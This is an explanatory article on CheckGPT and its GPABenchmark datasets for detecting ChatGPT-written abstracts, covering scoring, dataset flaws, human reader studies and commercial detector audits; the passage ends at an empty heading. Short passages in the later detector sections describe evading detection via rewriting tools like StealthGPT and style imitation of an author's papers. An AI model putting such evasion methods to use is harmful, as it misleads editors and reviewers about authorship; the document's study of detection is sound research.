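# CheckGPT and GPABenchmark: detecting research abstracts written by ChatGPT

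## The 2023 study and its collection of abstracts

CheckGPT is a program that judges whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the abstract of a research paper. Zeyan Liu, Zijun Yao, Fengjun Li and Bo Luo of the University of Kansas released it in June 2023, along with GPABenchmark, a collection of 600,000 human-written and ChatGPT-generated abstracts that they built to train and test it.

In their first paper, *Check Me If You Can*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) report that academics who read a mix of human and ChatGPT abstracts labelled about half of them correctly, no better than guessing. Three public detection tools missed most of the ChatGPT text. CheckGPT classified about 98 to 99% of its test abstracts correctly.

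Anyone quoting numbers from this work should check which version they come from. The first preprint went online on 7 June 2023. On 18 March 2024 the team replaced it with a much expanded text under a new title, *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which still carries the year of the first submission. This version introduced a bigger collection called GPABench2 and raised the number of human judges from 155 to more than 240. The formal publication, also titled *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), appeared in December 2024 in the proceedings of CCS, a leading computer security conference, and relies mainly on GPABench2. The project's code repository, *CheckGPT-v2* by the GitHub user liuzey, holds both collections.

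### Why abstracts

Most collections of ChatGPT text in early 2023 consisted of questions and answers. Casual human writing of that kind contains opinions, biases, emotion and grammatical mistakes, which help distinguish it from ChatGPT's. Liu and colleagues argued that abstracts offer few of these clues because they are formal and impersonal, usually have clean grammar, and follow an orderly structure much like the one ChatGPT uses by default. Abstracts also use specialised vocabulary, so a detector trained on chat would encounter a very different mix of words.

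Ordinary plagiarism checkers are little help in detecting ChatGPT's writing because they search for passages that match existing text, and ChatGPT produces a different text each time, even from the same prompt.

In 2022 Catherine Gao and colleagues had already tested 50 biomedical abstracts written by ChatGPT. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of that study, four human reviewers correctly identified 68% of the ChatGPT abstracts, an automatic classifier rated 34% of them as probably human, and a web-based plagiarism checker rated most of them as completely original. The 68% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the reviewers mistook human-written abstracts for ChatGPT's, because a reviewer who called every abstract machine-made would score 100% on the same measure.

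### How to score a detector

In this work, a detector is a program that labels a text as either human or ChatGPT. Suppose a detector is given 100 abstracts written by ChatGPT and 100 written by people. It labels 90 of the ChatGPT abstracts correctly and the other 10 as human. It also labels 5 of the human abstracts as ChatGPT and the other 95 correctly.

Its true positive rate, the share of ChatGPT texts that it flags, is 90/100, or 90%. Its true negative rate, the share of human texts that it labels as human, is 95/100, or 95%, so it wrongly flags the other 5%. Its accuracy, the share of all texts that it labels correctly, is (90 + 95)/200, or 92.5%. The F1 score combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct (90 out of 95) into one number between 0 and 1. It is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the false flags and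 the misses, which here is 180/(180 + 5 + 10), or about 0.92.

If the same detector is given 1,000 abstracts of which only 100 come from ChatGPT, it still catches 90 of those, but it also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 human abstracts (5%), so a third of the abstracts it flags are human-written. The detection and false positive rates are unchanged, while accuracy rises slightly to 94.5% and F1 drops to 0.77. The Kansas team tested CheckGPT on equal numbers of human and ChatGPT abstracts, a balance that a journal's submissions will rarely have. The two rates carry over to a different mix, provided the texts are of the same kind, but accuracy and F1 do not.

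### Three ways of using ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues reduced the use and misuse of ChatGPT in academic writing to three tasks. In the first, ChatGPT writes an abstract given only the title of a real paper. The simplest prompt for this in GPABench2, Prompt 1, gives the title and adds "Please write a paper abstract about it". Since ChatGPT never sees the paper, it has to make up the methods and results or stay vague about them.

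In the second task, ChatGPT gets the first half of a human abstract, counted in sentences, with the request "Please complete its second half with approximate {X} words". X is the number of words in the original second half, so the two versions come out at about the same length. The result is a completed abstract, but the detector receives only the second half that ChatGPT wrote, which the team compares with the second half of the human text.

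The third task is the mildest and probably the most common in real life. ChatGPT gets the whole human-written abstract and the request "Please rewrite it for clarity". It then polishes the text sentence by sentence.

The team took human-written computer science and physics abstracts from arXiv, a preprint server, and in the later version from conference proceedings too. Abstracts in the humanities and social sciences came from SSRN, another preprint collection, and cover history, philosophy, sociology and psychology. Liu and colleagues left out mathematics because they found its abstracts often too short to give either ChatGPT or a detector much text to work with.

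All the machine-generated text in the first version came from gpt-3.5-turbo, which the team considered the most capable of the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT at the time. Generating it took about eight weeks, mostly because the service was slow. Liu and colleagues paid 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so 450,000 texts of this length would have cost a few hundred dollars.

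### How big the collections are

GPABenchmark covers 50,000 papers in each of three disciplines, for a total of 150,000 human-written abstracts. ChatGPT produced one text per paper for each of the three tasks, adding 450,000 texts.

GPABench2 repeats this with four prompts per task instead of one. Prompt 1 contains only the basic request. Prompt 2 specifies the discipline and a style, Prompt 3 tells ChatGPT to act as an academic writer who knows the field, and Prompt 4 adds a list of detailed requirements. The main set therefore has 1.8 million ChatGPT texts (50,000 papers per discipline × 3 disciplines × 3 tasks × 4 prompts).

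The team also made 435,000 texts, for testing only, with ten more elaborate prompting techniques. In one, the team first gives ChatGPT three sample abstracts; in another, ChatGPT criticises its own draft and improves it. The team left one technique out of the polishing task, so there are 87 combinations of technique, task and discipline, and the total works out at 5,000 texts for each.

| | GPABenchmark (2023) | GPABench2 (2024) |
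|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Prompts per task | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT texts, main set | 450,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Extra test texts | – | 435,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 2,385,000 |

Liu and colleagues give the same total, 2.385 million, in the conclusion of the 2024 revision, but in its abstract they put the size at "over 2.8 million". The components in the table do not add up to the larger figure. The team may have counted the 435,000 test texts twice, which would give 2.82 million, but this is a guess.

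The storage estimate in the repository offers a rough check on the size of the main set. According to liuzey, the numerical features that CheckGPT computes take up about 52 gigabytes for every 50,000 texts and about 2.2 terabytes for all of GPABench2, which is enough for 42 batches of 50,000. The main set has 36 batches of ChatGPT text and three of human abstracts, and the human second halves for the completion task need another three. These also add up to 42, which supports using the lower figure.

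The 1.8 million texts in the main set come from 150,000 papers, with twelve machine versions of each, so the number of texts overstates their variety. Using more prompts makes it harder for a detector to succeed by learning the quirks of one instruction, but it adds no new subjects or kinds of writing.

### Are the human texts human?

A detector learns from its labels, so the abstracts labeled "human" must be written by people. For computer science and physics, Liu and colleagues tried to ensure this by using only papers posted in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. A few authors could still have used GPT-3, an earlier language model. As Liu and colleagues note, OpenAI released it by invitation in June 2020 and opened it to everyone in November 2021. For GPABench2, the team moved the cutoff back to 2019, before GPT-3 was released.

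In both versions, the team states the cutoff only for computer science and physics. If the humanities and social science abstracts include papers from the first months of ChatGPT, some texts labeled as human may be partly machine-written. There cannot have been many, since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and the team was collecting soon afterwards. If a detector correctly flagged one of these texts, the result would be counted as a false positive, and a detector trained on them would learn to classify similar text as human.

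With the earlier cutoff, however, the human-written abstracts become dated. Academic style and vocabulary change, and a detector trained only on human abstracts from 2019 or before has no examples of how researchers write now.

### Length as a clue

In the first version, polished abstracts averaged 152.6 words, about a fifth fewer than the 189.6 of the human abstracts. A program that only counted words could therefore beat chance on the polishing task. Liu and colleagues plotted the lengths and remarked on the difference, but they did not test how well a detector could do using length alone. It would probably not do very well, because human abstracts vary a great deal in length, and scores near 98% must depend mostly on something else. Still, CheckGPT processes the text at its full length, up to a limit that most abstracts never reach, and nothing in its design prevents it from using length.

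Lengths match more closely in the other two tasks. The abstracts ChatGPT wrote in full averaged 187.3 words, against 183.6 for human ones, and the halves it wrote to complete abstracts averaged 109.6, against 103.6. The full abstracts match partly because ChatGPT wrote longer ones than humans did in physics and shorter ones in the other two fields, so the differences largely cancel out in the average. A detector that handles a single discipline, as many of the team's do, could still use these differences.

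Specifying a word count in the polishing prompt, as in the completion prompt, could have remedied this. None of the four polishing prompts in GPABench2 specifies one either.

### What counts as ChatGPT's text

The most disputable label in GPABenchmark is the one on polished abstracts. The findings, the argument and most of the sentence order in these abstracts come from the human author, while ChatGPT supplied some of the wording. GPABenchmark still gives them the same label as abstracts that ChatGPT invented from a title.

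Liu and colleagues came close to conceding the problem when they tested Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard sometimes changed only a few words of an abstract, such as the tense of a verb. CheckGPT classified some of Bard's polished abstracts as human, and the team thought this "a reasonable decision" where the changes were so slight. That is fair, but it means the right label depends on how much the chatbot changed. The collection does not record this for abstracts polished by ChatGPT, and it labels them all as ChatGPT's, whether three words were altered or every sentence was rewritten.

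In the 2024 revision, the team limits its main aim to ChatGPT output that nobody has edited, to avoid the debate over mixed authorship. This excludes text that ChatGPT wrote and people then edited, but it doesn't address ChatGPT editing what people wrote, which is all the third task involves.

A high true positive rate on polished abstracts means that the detector can tell whether ChatGPT has edited a text. How useful this is depends on the rule someone wants to enforce. Liu and colleagues mention that the journal *Nature* required authors to disclose their use of language models, while ICML, a machine learning conference, had banned text that such models generate. Polishing may well be relevant to a disclosure rule, but it is weak evidence of cheating, and a researcher who asked ChatGPT to tidy up the English would have good reason to object to the label.

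For completed abstracts, the team removed the human-written part and tested the detector on the half that ChatGPT wrote. Every word of that half is ChatGPT's, so the label is accurate. But the score for this task applies to text that has already been cut at the right sentence, and an editor with a suspicious submission does not know where that is.

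## Human readers and public detectors, 2023 to 2026

To find out how well academics can spot ChatGPT's abstracts unaided, Liu and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to faculty, researchers and graduate students at the University of Kansas. Physicists at the university passed it to collaborators at a large research organisation in Europe. Participants picked the discipline they knew best, answered a few questions about their experience, and labelled three abstracts as human or ChatGPT's. The team drew the abstracts at random from those written by humans, written by ChatGPT or polished by ChatGPT, and left out those ChatGPT had completed. Abstracts from the polishing task came with a hint that the text was either entirely human or written by a human and then polished by ChatGPT.

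In Experiment 1, 155 people made 465 judgements and got 48.82% of them right. In Experiment 2, a second group of 87 people first saw three labelled pairs, each with one human and one ChatGPT abstract, from the same discipline and task as the abstracts they would judge. This group got 61.69% of 261 judgements right.

| Group | People, Exp. 1 | Correct, Exp. 1 | People, Exp. 2 | Correct, Exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
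| Everyone | 155 | 48.8% | 87 | 61.7% |
| Faculty | 44 | 49.2% | 28 | 59.5% |
| Researchers | 30 | 50.0% | 28 | 58.3% |
| Students | 81 | 48.1% | 31 | 66.7% |
| Computer science | 57 | 50.3% | 33 | 60.6% |
| Physics | 48 | 53.5% | 25 | 60.0% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 50 | 42.7% | 29 | 64.4% |

The differences between groups within each experiment may well be noise. The 25 physicists in Experiment 2 made only 75 judgements, so their score could easily be off by ten percentage points, and the humanities group came last among the disciplines in one experiment and first in the other. Experience made no visible difference in Experiment 1, where people who had published papers scored 48.7%, compared with 49.0% for those who had not.

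The task seems to have mattered more. Participants recognised 43.8% of the abstracts ChatGPT wrote and 37.5% of those it polished in Experiment 1, and 66.1% and 50.9% in Experiment 2.

### What the readers' scores mean

In Experiment 1, readers called 40.3% of ChatGPT's abstracts and 42.7% of the human abstracts artificial, so an "artificial" verdict was no evidence that ChatGPT had written the abstract. They labeled 57.3% of the human abstracts correctly only because they tended to answer "human" whichever kind they were reading. Twenty-one of the 155 readers got all three abstracts right, and about 19 (one in eight) would have done so by flipping a coin.

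In Experiment 2, by contrast, readers called 58.8% of ChatGPT's abstracts and 35.9% of the human ones artificial. The 87 readers were right 61.69% of the time overall, and a group that size would score that high by guessing less than once in a thousand tries. Twenty-four readers got all three abstracts right, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. This need not mean that a few readers were gifted, since about 20 perfect scores would be expected if everyone had the same 62% chance on each abstract.

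Liu and colleagues conclude that people are "unable to distinguish" ChatGPT's abstracts from human ones, with or without reference examples. That is too strong for Experiment 2, where a few minutes with six labelled abstracts apparently helped. They are right, however, that accuracy remained too low for reliable identification. Readers flagged more than a third of human abstracts as ChatGPT's, so their judgement alone does not justify accusing an author.

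The examples may not account for all of the improvement. The June 2023 version of the paper contains only Experiment 1, so the second group probably took part later, after more months of seeing ChatGPT's writing. The groups may also have differed in who chose to respond. Still, the second group did better in every role and every discipline, so a change in the mix of participants is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

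Both experiments measured quick impressions. The median participant finished Experiment 1 in 108 seconds. The three abstracts total roughly 500 words, so reading them in that time means close to 300 words a minute, with no time left for the background questions or for reconsidering an answer. In Experiment 2, participants had nine abstracts, about 1,600 words, and the median time was 229 seconds. Liu and colleagues take the longer time as a sign that people studied the examples, but at over 400 words a minute most of them must have been skimming. The team reports no payment or reward for correct answers. Each person judged only three abstracts, too few to distinguish skill from luck, and most participants came from one university. A referee with more time and motivation might do better.

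### Public detectors in 2023

Liu and colleagues also tested three online tools that were publicly available at the time: GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a classifier from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Because the tools were slow or charged for use, the team sampled 300 human abstracts and their ChatGPT counterparts for each of three tasks in each of three disciplines. That makes 2,700 pairs. The paper gives the total as 2,400, which is probably a mistake, since it reports results for all nine combinations of task and discipline.

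Averaged over the three disciplines, the tools did as follows.

| Tool | Human abstracts passed | Written abstracts caught | Completed abstracts caught | Polished abstracts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 98.2% | 42.5% | 22.2% | 8.1% |
| ZeroGPT | 97.5% | 76.0% | 32.6% | 10.2% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 65.2% | 71.2% | 38.2% | 5.5% |

GPTZero and ZeroGPT rarely labeled human writing as AI-generated, but they missed most of the text that ChatGPT had completed or polished. OpenAI's classifier did much better than its 65.2% score suggests. It gave one of five verdicts, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated, and the team counted the middle one, "unclear", as wrong for both human and ChatGPT text. Some of the remaining 35% were therefore "unclear" verdicts. The classifier's average verdict on human abstracts fell on the "unlikely" side in all nine conditions.

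The detectors' results also varied widely between disciplines. GPTZero caught 72% of abstracts written by ChatGPT in the humanities and social sciences but only 25.3% in physics. OpenAI's classifier did best in computer science, at 80.7%, and worst in the humanities, at 63%.

A stricter threshold probably would not have improved ZeroGPT's results on polished text much. The team converted ZeroGPT's verdicts to a scale from 0 (human) to 8 (AI) and set the threshold at 4. Polished computer science abstracts averaged 0.35 and human ones 0.20, so ZeroGPT scored the two almost the same. The gap was wider in the humanities, where the averages were 2.15 and 0.64.

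Liu and colleagues also ran four open-source detectors without retraining them and reported F1 scores. On polished abstracts, two of the four scored between 0.665 and 0.682, about the same as a program that flags every text, which would score 0.667 when half the texts are ChatGPT's (200/(200 + 100), for 100 of each kind). A detector that OpenAI had built for GPT-2, a 2019 model, scored between 0.07 and 0.22 across the tasks because it missed nearly all the ChatGPT text.

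The team concedes that comparing the three online tools directly with CheckGPT would be unfair, because the tools were not trained specifically on academic writing. Detectors trained on the team's abstracts have an advantage when tested on others from the same collection. Still, the test shows that an editor who pasted a polished abstract into one of these tools in early 2023 would almost always have got the wrong answer, or none. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

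### Can practice make a reader reliable?

Long experience with language models may help readers more than six labelled examples do. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork. The readers judged a mix of articles from American newspapers and magazines and articles that language models had written under the same headlines. Four readers did not use language models for writing. They flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing, like the academics in Experiment 1. The other five regularly used language models to write or edit, and they flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and only 3 to 4% of the human ones.

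The five regular users judged 300 articles in all, half of them by AI, including some that the team had paraphrased or deliberately disguised. Their majority vote was wrong on one article. Russell and colleagues gave them no training or feedback. The team first noticed one very accurate reader in a mixed group of five, then recruited four more with similar habits, and all four did well on the same articles. Recruiting readers by their habits gives better evidence than selecting the best performers afterwards, though five people is still very few. One of the five caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new at the time, and none of the 30 that the team had asked the model to disguise.

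These readers worked under more favourable conditions than the Kansas academics. They earned $2 per article, had to write a paragraph explaining each verdict, and read magazine prose, in which the words chatbots use often and their tidy, optimistic endings stand out. Russell and colleagues make no claim about scientific papers.

Studies of abstracts since then have mostly found that readers perform near chance. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 33 people with machine learning expertise whether abstracts were human-written, AI-generated, or human-written and then AI-edited. They got 35 of 98 right, when guessing would have got about 33. They answered "AI-generated" or "AI-edited" for 53% of the abstracts that involved AI and 56% of those that did not. They recognised only 3 of the 33 fully generated abstracts, even though these came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small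 open model. Everyone in the study's wider sample of 69 had used language models, and about 70% claimed a good or in-depth understanding of them, so general familiarity with the models is evidently not enough to recognise their abstracts.

Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, used newer models and a tighter design. They took 15 published urology studies and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write an abstract from the body of the paper. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, then judged all 60 abstracts. They called 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 37.6% of the human ones artificial, which is a little better than guessing. They flagged 56.8% of GPT-5.5's abstracts but only 40.0% of Claude's, close to the rate for the human ones. GPT-5.5's abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as the human abstracts or those of either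 other model, which may be why reviewers flagged them more often.

The urologists' confidence did not predict whether they were right, and they agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. Pooling verdicts worked well for Russell and colleagues, but it helps only if readers can detect real differences between human and AI text, and the urologists mostly could not. Hack and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which twenty reviewers scored 44.7% on ear, nose and throat abstracts. Both studies used recent human abstracts, some of which may contain undisclosed AI editing, so a few of the apparent false alarms could be correct.

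Results are better for other academic texts. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a 2025 experiment by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers judged excerpts resembling academic theses, with results almost identical to those of Experiment 2. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. They could compare all 32 proposals with one another, much as Experiment 2's participants could compare their examples. Several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.8, classified all 32 correctly.

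| Readers | Material | AI text called AI | Human text called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 academics, no examples | Abstracts | 40% | 43% |
| 87 academics, after examples | Abstracts | 59% | 36% |
| 4 people who don't write with AI | News and magazine articles | 57% | 52% |
| 5 people who often write with AI | News and magazine articles | 93% | 3–4% |
| 63 university lecturers | Thesis-like excerpts | 57% | 36% |
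| 33 machine learning readers | Abstracts | 53% | 56% |
| 8 urologists | Abstracts | 49% | 38% |
| 4 physics reviewers | Research proposals | 79% | 28% |

The gap between the last two columns measures readers' skill, and on abstracts it never exceeds 23 points. A lack of subject knowledge does not seem to explain this, since the urologists were reading urology. The poor results could come from the genre, which offers few clues, or from testing readers without the right kind of practice. Testing abstracts on people who, like the five regular users, spend their working days editing chatbot prose would help distinguish these explanations, but no one has done so.

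### Commercial detectors since 2025

Commercial detectors have improved far more clearly than readers have. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (September 2025), Jabarian and Imas audited three commercial detectors (GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai) and an open-source detector trained on GPT-2's output. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each with the same substance in different words.

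With every detector's cut-off set at the middle of its scale, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed up to 37% of the text by Claude Opus 4. The open-source detector flagged 95% of the human passages, which makes it useless at that setting.

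When Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detection, GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

The six genres were news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of customer review, none of them academic. Many of the passages ran to several hundred words, which gives a detector more to work with than an abstract does. The blog posts, at about 200 words, are closest to an abstract in length. All three commercial tools wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of the human-written posts, but the cut-offs were tuned to each genre, which makes the tools look somewhat better than they are.

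Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words, including 165 scientific passages by researchers who had posted their papers before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged one. A detector with a false positive rate of nearly 2% could still make no errors on 165 passages, and the uncertainty is larger than this suggests because each researcher contributed five passages.

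Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 99 scientific passages from short prompts. GPTZero detected 98 of them, and the other two detectors detected all 99. In 2023, GPTZero had detected 42.5% of abstracts written by ChatGPT. The two tests used texts of different lengths from different models, so it is hard to tell how much the detector itself improved, but length alone is very unlikely to explain such a large change.

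The detectors did worse when Epoch AI showed the models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. They missed 24% to 29% of the scientific passages, but at most 5% of the fiction. Pangram had the most trouble with Gemini's imitations, missing 16 of 33. Someone can therefore still hide a chatbot's authorship fairly often by giving it a few old papers to imitate. Neither audit covers the more innocent case of a human abstract lightly polished by a chatbot, on which the tools of 2023 did worst.

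## How CheckGPT works and what it scored

The first version of CheckGPT missed fewer than two in a hundred polished abstracts, while the public tools of 2023 missed about nine in ten or more. CheckGPT combines RoBERTa-large with a small classifier. Meta had already trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, to predict hidden words in a huge collection of general text. Liu and colleagues trained the classifier to tell from RoBERTa's output whether a human or ChatGPT wrote a text. They worked only from ChatGPT's texts, without access to the model itself.

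### From abstract to verdict

A tokenizer first splits the abstract into tokens. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, and a 190-word abstract has perhaps 250. RoBERTa then converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of 1,024 numbers that depend on the surrounding words. The word "field" therefore gets different numbers in a physics abstract than in a sociology abstract.

The classifier passes these vectors through two LSTM (long short-term memory) layers. An LSTM processes a sequence one token at a time and updates a running memory. Training determines what it keeps and what it drops. Both layers are bidirectional, so half of each layer runs from the first token to the last and the other half runs backwards. Each half produces 256 numbers per token, so each layer produces 512.

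An attention layer after each LSTM condenses the vectors for all the tokens into one by taking a weighted average. The classifier joins the two averages end to end and computes two probabilities from the result. In symbols:

E = (e₁, …, eₙ)

h₁ = LSTM₁(E), r₁ = ATTN₁(h₁)

h₂ = LSTM₂(h₁), r₂ = ATTN₂(h₂)

(p_g, p_h) = Softmax(FC(Dropout(r₁ ⊕ r₂)))

Here n is the number of tokens and eᵢ is RoBERTa's vector for token i. The two LSTMs output h₁ and h₂, whose weighted averages are r₁ and r₂, and ⊕ joins the averages into one vector of 1,024 numbers. During training, dropout sets a random half of these numbers to zero so that the classifier cannot rely on just a few of them. FC is a dense layer that multiplies the vector by a table of trained weights to get two scores. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, with p_g for ChatGPT and p_h for human, and the larger one decides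 the label.

Zeyan Liu put the code for the first version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in June 2023. It shows how the attention layers set their weights. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the LSTM's outputs at each position, then

aᵢ = exp(max(0, w·uᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(max(0, w·uⱼ)), r = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ

where w is a trained vector of 512 numbers and w·uᵢ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The better a position's output matches w, the larger its weight aᵢ in the average r.

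The code on Hugging Face also pads every text with zeros to 512 positions, and neither the LSTMs nor the attention layers skip the padding. An abstract of 250 tokens leaves 262 positions empty, so the classifier can detect a text's length from the padding, and polished abstracts in GPABenchmark tend to be shorter than human-written ones.

### Training a small part of a large model

For each training text, the team calculates a cross-entropy loss:

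L(θ) = −[y_g log p_g + y_h log p_h]

θ stands for all the numbers that training can change. For a ChatGPT text y_g is 1 and y_h is 0, and for a human text it is the other way round, so only the probability of the correct label counts. If ChatGPT wrote the text and p_g is 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01, a confident mistake, it is 4.6. Training adjusts θ in small steps to bring the average loss down.

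The team froze all of RoBERTa-large's parameters, about 355 million adjustable numbers, and trained only the classifier. The layer sizes in the code give 2,625,536 parameters for the first LSTM, 1,576,960 for the second, 1,024 for the two attention layers combined and 2,050 for the dense layer. The total is 4,205,570, a little over 1% of RoBERTa's.

Liu and colleagues give several reasons for this design. A small classifier takes little computing power to train and is less likely to overfit, that is, to memorise its training examples instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. Users can also swap RoBERTa for another language model. And a journal can run the whole system on its own computer, as it may have to if its rules forbid sending unpublished manuscripts to an outside service. According to liuzey, a graphics card with 2 gigabytes of memory is enough.

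### Accuracy on the benchmark

In their first version, Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each task in each discipline. For each detector, they used 80% of the texts for training (40,000 human and 40,000 ChatGPT) and 20% for testing (10,000 of each). For GPABench2, they did the same for each of the four prompts. The table shows the percentage of test texts that the detectors labelled correctly, with the range over the four prompts for GPABench2.

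| | Computer science | Physics | Humanities and social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, GPABenchmark | 99.97 | 99.99 | 99.93 |
| Completed, GPABenchmark | 99.32 | 97.93 | 98.79 |
| Polished, GPABenchmark | 98.39 | 99.08 | 98.47 |
| Written, GPABench2 | 99.96–100 | 100 | 99.97–99.99 |
| Completed, GPABench2 | 99.64–99.77 | 99.54–99.75 | 99.58–99.78 |
| Polished, GPABench2 | 99.28–99.51 | 99.36–99.65 | 99.31–99.49 |

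The weakest result, on completed physics abstracts in the first version, is probably due to the short input. Physics abstracts are shorter than those in the other two disciplines, and the detector receives only half of each abstract for this task.

Error rates on completed and polished abstracts fell in every discipline between the two versions, mostly by more than half, although the detectors' design and the amount of training data for each stayed the same. The second version has different human abstracts and reworded prompts, and ChatGPT may also have changed. The team doesn't say which of these made the task easier.

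An editor does not know in advance how an author used ChatGPT, so a single detector for all tasks, prompts and disciplines is a more realistic test. In the second version, it caught at least 99.58% of the ChatGPT texts in every combination of task and discipline, and wrongly flagged between 0.45% and 0.84% of the human ones. The team also trained a detector to label texts as human or as written, completed or polished by ChatGPT, and it was right 98.51% of the time. This would be more useful to a journal that allows polishing but forbids generated text. Text length may again explain part of the accuracy, if the completed texts were half-abstracts as in the other tests.

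### Do the test texts overlap with the training texts?

Every ChatGPT abstract in these collections has a human counterpart about the same paper. A clean test would keep each pair together in either the training set or the test set, so that the detector is tested only on new papers. The first version's code on Hugging Face instead assigns each abstract to training or testing individually at random, so a human abstract can be in the training set while its polished copy is in the test set. With an 80/20 split, this separates about 32% of pairs, and about 80% of the test texts have their counterpart in the training set.

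This overlap probably didn't inflate the scores. Each abstract's counterpart has the opposite label, so a detector that had memorised the subject matter of a training abstract would tend to mislabel its counterpart in the test set.

Repeats with the same label would be more worrying. GPABench2 has four polished versions of every abstract, all labelled as ChatGPT's, and liuzey describes a single file of human abstracts for both the writing and polishing tasks. If a combined detector is trained on one polished version and tested on another, its training data already included a near copy with the correct label. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they kept all versions of a paper together in either the training set or the test set.

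A smaller problem is that the code on Hugging Face measures accuracy on the test set after each epoch (one pass through the training texts) and keeps the version of the detector that did best. The reported figure is then the best of up to 100 attempts on the same test. With 20,000 test texts, luck can't add much to the score, perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. The uploaded training script would also stop with an error when comparing the scores, so the team must have used a different copy for its results, and that copy could differ in other ways.

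### How much the design adds

Liu and colleagues trained several other kinds of detector on GPABench2 for comparison. One uses a set of decision trees to combine hand-made language features, such as readability scores and counts of different parts of speech. Seven others rely on how predictable a text's words are to a language model. The team also fine-tuned all the parameters of four language models (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). The table gives F1 scores, with the range over the three disciplines. Its first row is a RoBERTa model that other researchers had fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers to questions, which the team tested without further training.

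| Detector | Trained on abstracts | Written | Polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on questions and answers | No | 0.710–0.795 | 0.722–0.805 |
| Seven predictability measures | Yes | 0.525–0.925 | 0.558–0.808 |
| Hand-made features | Yes | 0.963–0.980 | 0.774–0.798 |
| Four fully fine-tuned language models | Yes | 0.995–0.999 | 0.956–0.993 |
| CheckGPT | Yes | 0.999–1.000 | 0.993–0.994 |

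Abstracts that ChatGPT wrote from a title are easy to detect, even without a language model. In the first version, Liu and colleagues used only word frequencies and a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, and got 96.5% of these right in computer science and 98.2% in physics. The same method got only 52% to 73% right on polished abstracts. So CheckGPT's near-perfect scores on abstracts written from a title are not much of an achievement, and its scores on polished abstracts are a better measure of how well it works.

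Most of CheckGPT's advantage over the public tools comes from training a language model on abstracts. On polished abstracts, RoBERTa scored at most 0.805 when trained on questions and answers, while all four models fine-tuned on abstracts, including RoBERTa, scored at least 0.956. The training data alone is not enough, since models that used hand-made features were trained on the same data and stayed below 0.8. CheckGPT's own design adds a little more. On polished abstracts, it beat the best fine-tuned model by 0.020 in the humanities and social sciences, 0.010 in computer science and 0.001 in physics.

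To find out which parts of the design matter, the team replaced them one at a time.

| Text vectors from | Classifier | Accuracy on polished abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa's standard simple head | 94.08% |
| RoBERTa | Simple head on the average of all token vectors | 95.93% |
| RoBERTa | Convolutional network | 96.49% |
| RoBERTa | LSTMs without attention | 98.92% |
| GloVe | LSTMs with attention | 95.90% |
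| BERT | LSTMs with attention | 97.81% |
| RoBERTa | LSTMs with attention (CheckGPT) | 99.39% |

With the simple head, the detector mislabelled 59 polished or human abstracts in every 1,000. The LSTMs cut this to 11 and attention to 6. Surprisingly, GloVe, a much older method that gives each word the same 100 numbers in every context, did better with CheckGPT's classifier on top than frozen RoBERTa did with a simple head. Much of the evidence of polishing must therefore lie in the sequence of words, which the LSTMs can pick up even from crude vectors. All seven combinations scored at least 99.77% on written abstracts, so the choice hardly matters there.

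### Training time

CheckGPT takes about 120 seconds per epoch to train on an Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card. Fine-tuning BERT or RoBERTa in full takes over 1,000 seconds on the newer 4090, and GPT-2 takes over 6,000.

These figures somewhat overstate how much faster CheckGPT is to train. Because RoBERTa is frozen, its output for a given text never changes, so the team computes it once and saves it. The 120 seconds cover only training on the saved vectors. Liu and colleagues report about 0.03 seconds per text in testing. If that includes running RoBERTa, preparing 100,000 texts takes around 50 minutes before training starts, about as long as three epochs of full fine-tuning. CheckGPT still saves time for anyone who trains many classifiers on the same abstracts, as the team did, but much less for someone who trains one.

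### What gives ChatGPT away

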